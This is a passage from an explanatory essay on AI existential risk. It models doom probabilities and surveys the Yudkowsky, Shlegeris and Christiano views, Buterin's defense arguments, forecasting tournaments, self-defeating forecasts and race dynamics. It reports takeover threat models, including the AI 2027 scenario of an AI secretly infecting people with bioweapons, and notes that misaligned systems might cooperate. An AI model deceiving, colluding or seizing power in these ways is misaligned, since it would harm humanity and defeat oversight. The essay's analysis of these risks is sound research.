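The values of r and s depend on which response a person has in mind. Suppose q is 80%. If a research program has a 70% chance of happening and a 10% chance of working, P is 74%. If a worldwide halt has a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of working, P is 73%. A pessimist can switch between these arguments without noticing, and an optimist can wrongly combine the research program's 70% chance of happening with the halt's 90% chance of working.

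Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, stresses that people will have few chances to learn. He compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its owners can learn a lot while it is small, but they can't find out whether those lessons apply to an adult until it is strong enough to burn the city down. Slower growth gives them more time to study the young dragon but doesn't remove this final test.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that two situations can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thinks that Yudkowsky has to show which changes would make safety methods fail, and that researchers could learn much of what they need from weaker systems if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary case in which two dozen things change when AI becomes strong enough to take over. Half of the changes show earlier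 signs and researchers foresee half of the rest, but the remaining six surprise them. He added that no real society would be careful enough to do even that well.

Yudkowsky thus rejects both optimistic assumptions, and his conclusion would hold even if one of them were true. If q is 80% and r and s are both 10%, P is 79%. If he became certain of a full response, P would fall only to 72%.

Paul Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's view of how humanity is likely to respond to AI risk. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) writes that he expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious existential risk, and thinks the world may respond unproductively even then. In 2019 he thought there was about an even chance that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, but COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

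He is still far less pessimistic overall. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which includes ways of going wrong other than takeover.

Much of the difference comes from how hard he believes alignment is. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right at the first critical moment, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also expects AI to help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks nobody knows how hard the problem is, because society has put so little effort into it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence safety team, seemed to share some of that uncertainty in 2023, when he put the risk between 10% and 90%.

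Christiano says companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it. He sees this as a reason for the institutional problem to be much worse than the scientific one. He states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them, so they are better evidence of where the two differ than of who is right. But his views show that a person can doubt the proportional-response claim and still think humanity will probably keep control of AI.

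### Defenses that improve too

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the worse one, America races China, and in 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone by secretly infecting people with biological weapons, then triggering the weapons with a chemical spray.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also expects cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin asks what would happen if the defenders got better technology as well.

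Buterin suggests that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission of disease fourfold. Telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so the measures would bring that number down to one or less. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings.

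He makes similar arguments about hacking and manipulation. Developers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it, and people could have an AI loyal to them that warns of attempts at deception. The defenses would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if it faced a high chance of partial failure.

These defenses work only if the leading AI doesn't control local security forces and cannot disable them all at once, and if people still want to defend themselves. Buterin says his biological measures would not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones. He also expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, which would give defenders more time, and he calls his arguments speculative.

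This is close to a technological version of sleepwalk bias, in which forecasters imagine an attacker's progress more vividly than everyone else's reaction. It could lower q, because companies would sell some of these protections anyway, and it could raise s. But the second-strongest AI helps only if it is on humanity's side, and several misaligned systems might cooperate. Filters also have to be installed before they protect anyone. Governments let their mask stockpiles run down before COVID-19, though masks were cheap and needed no new technology.

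### What forecasters expect

Superforecasters have given some of the lowest estimates. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI, or AI with a similarly large effect, would arrive by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled but stayed low.

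The records of superforecasters and experts on other questions don't settle which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

A smaller project in 2023 looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future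 in which AI ruled over a large human population would not count.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that society's response was one of several main sources of disagreement. The groups also disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI. These other disagreements mostly concern q. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments.

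Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the skeptics. Many skeptics may therefore be pessimistic about AI without expecting disaster this century.

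Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The newest figures come from a survey in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

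| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid case, it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. These estimates are conditional on AI's ability, not on the human response. Each figure already includes whatever effort the expert expects, so nobody can work out q, r or s from it.

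The overall estimate also depends on how likely each world is. If these were the only two possibilities, the risk by 2100 would be 3.6% if the rapid one had a 20% chance and 6% if it had a 50% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, which would raise the overall estimate even if the estimate for each world stayed the same.

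The experts' written reasons are more relevant to the proportional-response claim. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such a warning therefore seems much more likely to them than a global catastrophe, though it would help only if people responded well.

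They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the survey's conditions, because the company had already released them. Even blocking a first release would fall far short of the full response that r represents.

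### When the forecast changes the response

Schubert noted that a prediction of disaster can make itself false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which builds on his post, argues that this puts scientists in an awkward position. If climate scientists assume strong policies in their predictions, they may weaken the concern that produces those policies.

Suppose q is 80%, s is 90%, and r, the chance of a full response, equals whatever p(doom) a respected forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the true chance of doom falls to 22%. If the forecaster then corrected the estimate to 22%, people would calm down and the true chance would rise to 64%. With a forecast of 10%, it would be 73%.

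One forecast comes true. If f is the published figure, it has to satisfy

f = 0.8(1 − 0.9f)

so f is about 47%. A reader of the post pointed out that such a stable forecast must exist as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. It may not exist if people react suddenly. Suppose they respond fully to any forecast above 50% and ignore anything lower. A forecast above 50% then leaves an 8% chance of doom, and any other forecast leaves an 80% chance, so no published number can be right.

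The effect is weaker when the problem is hard. If s is 30%, a forecast of 80% lowers the true chance only to 61%, and the stable forecast is about 65%. Pessimists who think alignment is extremely difficult have less reason to worry that their warnings will make their forecasts wrong.

The post recommends publishing conditional estimates, one for a weak response and one for a strong one. These aren't self-defeating, and they show people how much their choices matter. Some unconditional forecasts are also safe to publish, because the people involved know that the forecasts assume they will do their jobs. The footballer Mohamed Salah, for example, keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win.

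### Responses that make things worse

A government can treat AI as a grave danger and respond by racing to build it before a rival does. Buterin thinks this would increase the risk. If one AI gets far ahead of the others, nobody else has the technology to defend against it, and a government that ties the AI closely to the military may make it harder to align. He worries about the assumption that humanity's only hope is for a well-meaning developer to win.

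Racing matters most to people who start with a low q. Suppose q is 10% and there is a 50% chance of a full response with an s of 90%. The original formula gives a P of 5.5%. But if the other 50% consists of a 30% chance of a race that raises the danger to 40% and a 20% chance of no response, P rises to 14.5%, which is higher than the 10% chance of doom if everybody did nothing. A low q guarantees a low P only if people don't make matters worse.

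If q is 80%, the same probabilities give a P of 44% without the race. A 30% chance of a race that raises the danger to 95% increases P only to about 49%, because an estimate that is already high has less room to rise.

Improvements in government policy could raise the risk from AI if they come in the wrong order. The post *Valley of bad civilizational adequacy* considers policies that would make society richer but might also bring advanced AI sooner, such as admitting more skilled immigrants, building more housing around San Francisco, and producing cheap nuclear and renewable power. If governments became wise enough to adopt these policies before they became wise enough to manage AI, the danger could increase. The "valley" is this period of greater danger, which further improvement would eventually reduce.

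For example, suppose q is 80%, r is 50% and s is 90%, so P is 44%. Better government raises r to 60%, but faster growth leaves less time for safety research and lowers s to 60%, so P rises to 51%. If government then improves enough to raise r to 90% and s to 70%, P falls to 30%.

The post offers several objections to its own argument. If advanced AI is very close, housing and energy policy will change too slowly to matter. If it is far away, people would endure decades of stagnation for little benefit, and the stagnation could lead to political instability or permanent decline. A government sensible enough to adopt these policies may also be more likely to handle AI well. More skilled people in technology centers could speed up safety research as well as AI development, although cheap energy seems more likely to help companies run large training experiments. The post describes these objections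 as unconvincing even in combination, and its own conclusion as very distasteful.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on growth gives some support to both sides, since they found that faster growth could raise or lower the danger from inventing new technologies. A commenter on the post thought the valley might exist but doubted that it should affect anyone's decisions. The commenter argued that the people worried about AI cannot stop the people building it, so they can only try to make society wiser before the builders succeed.
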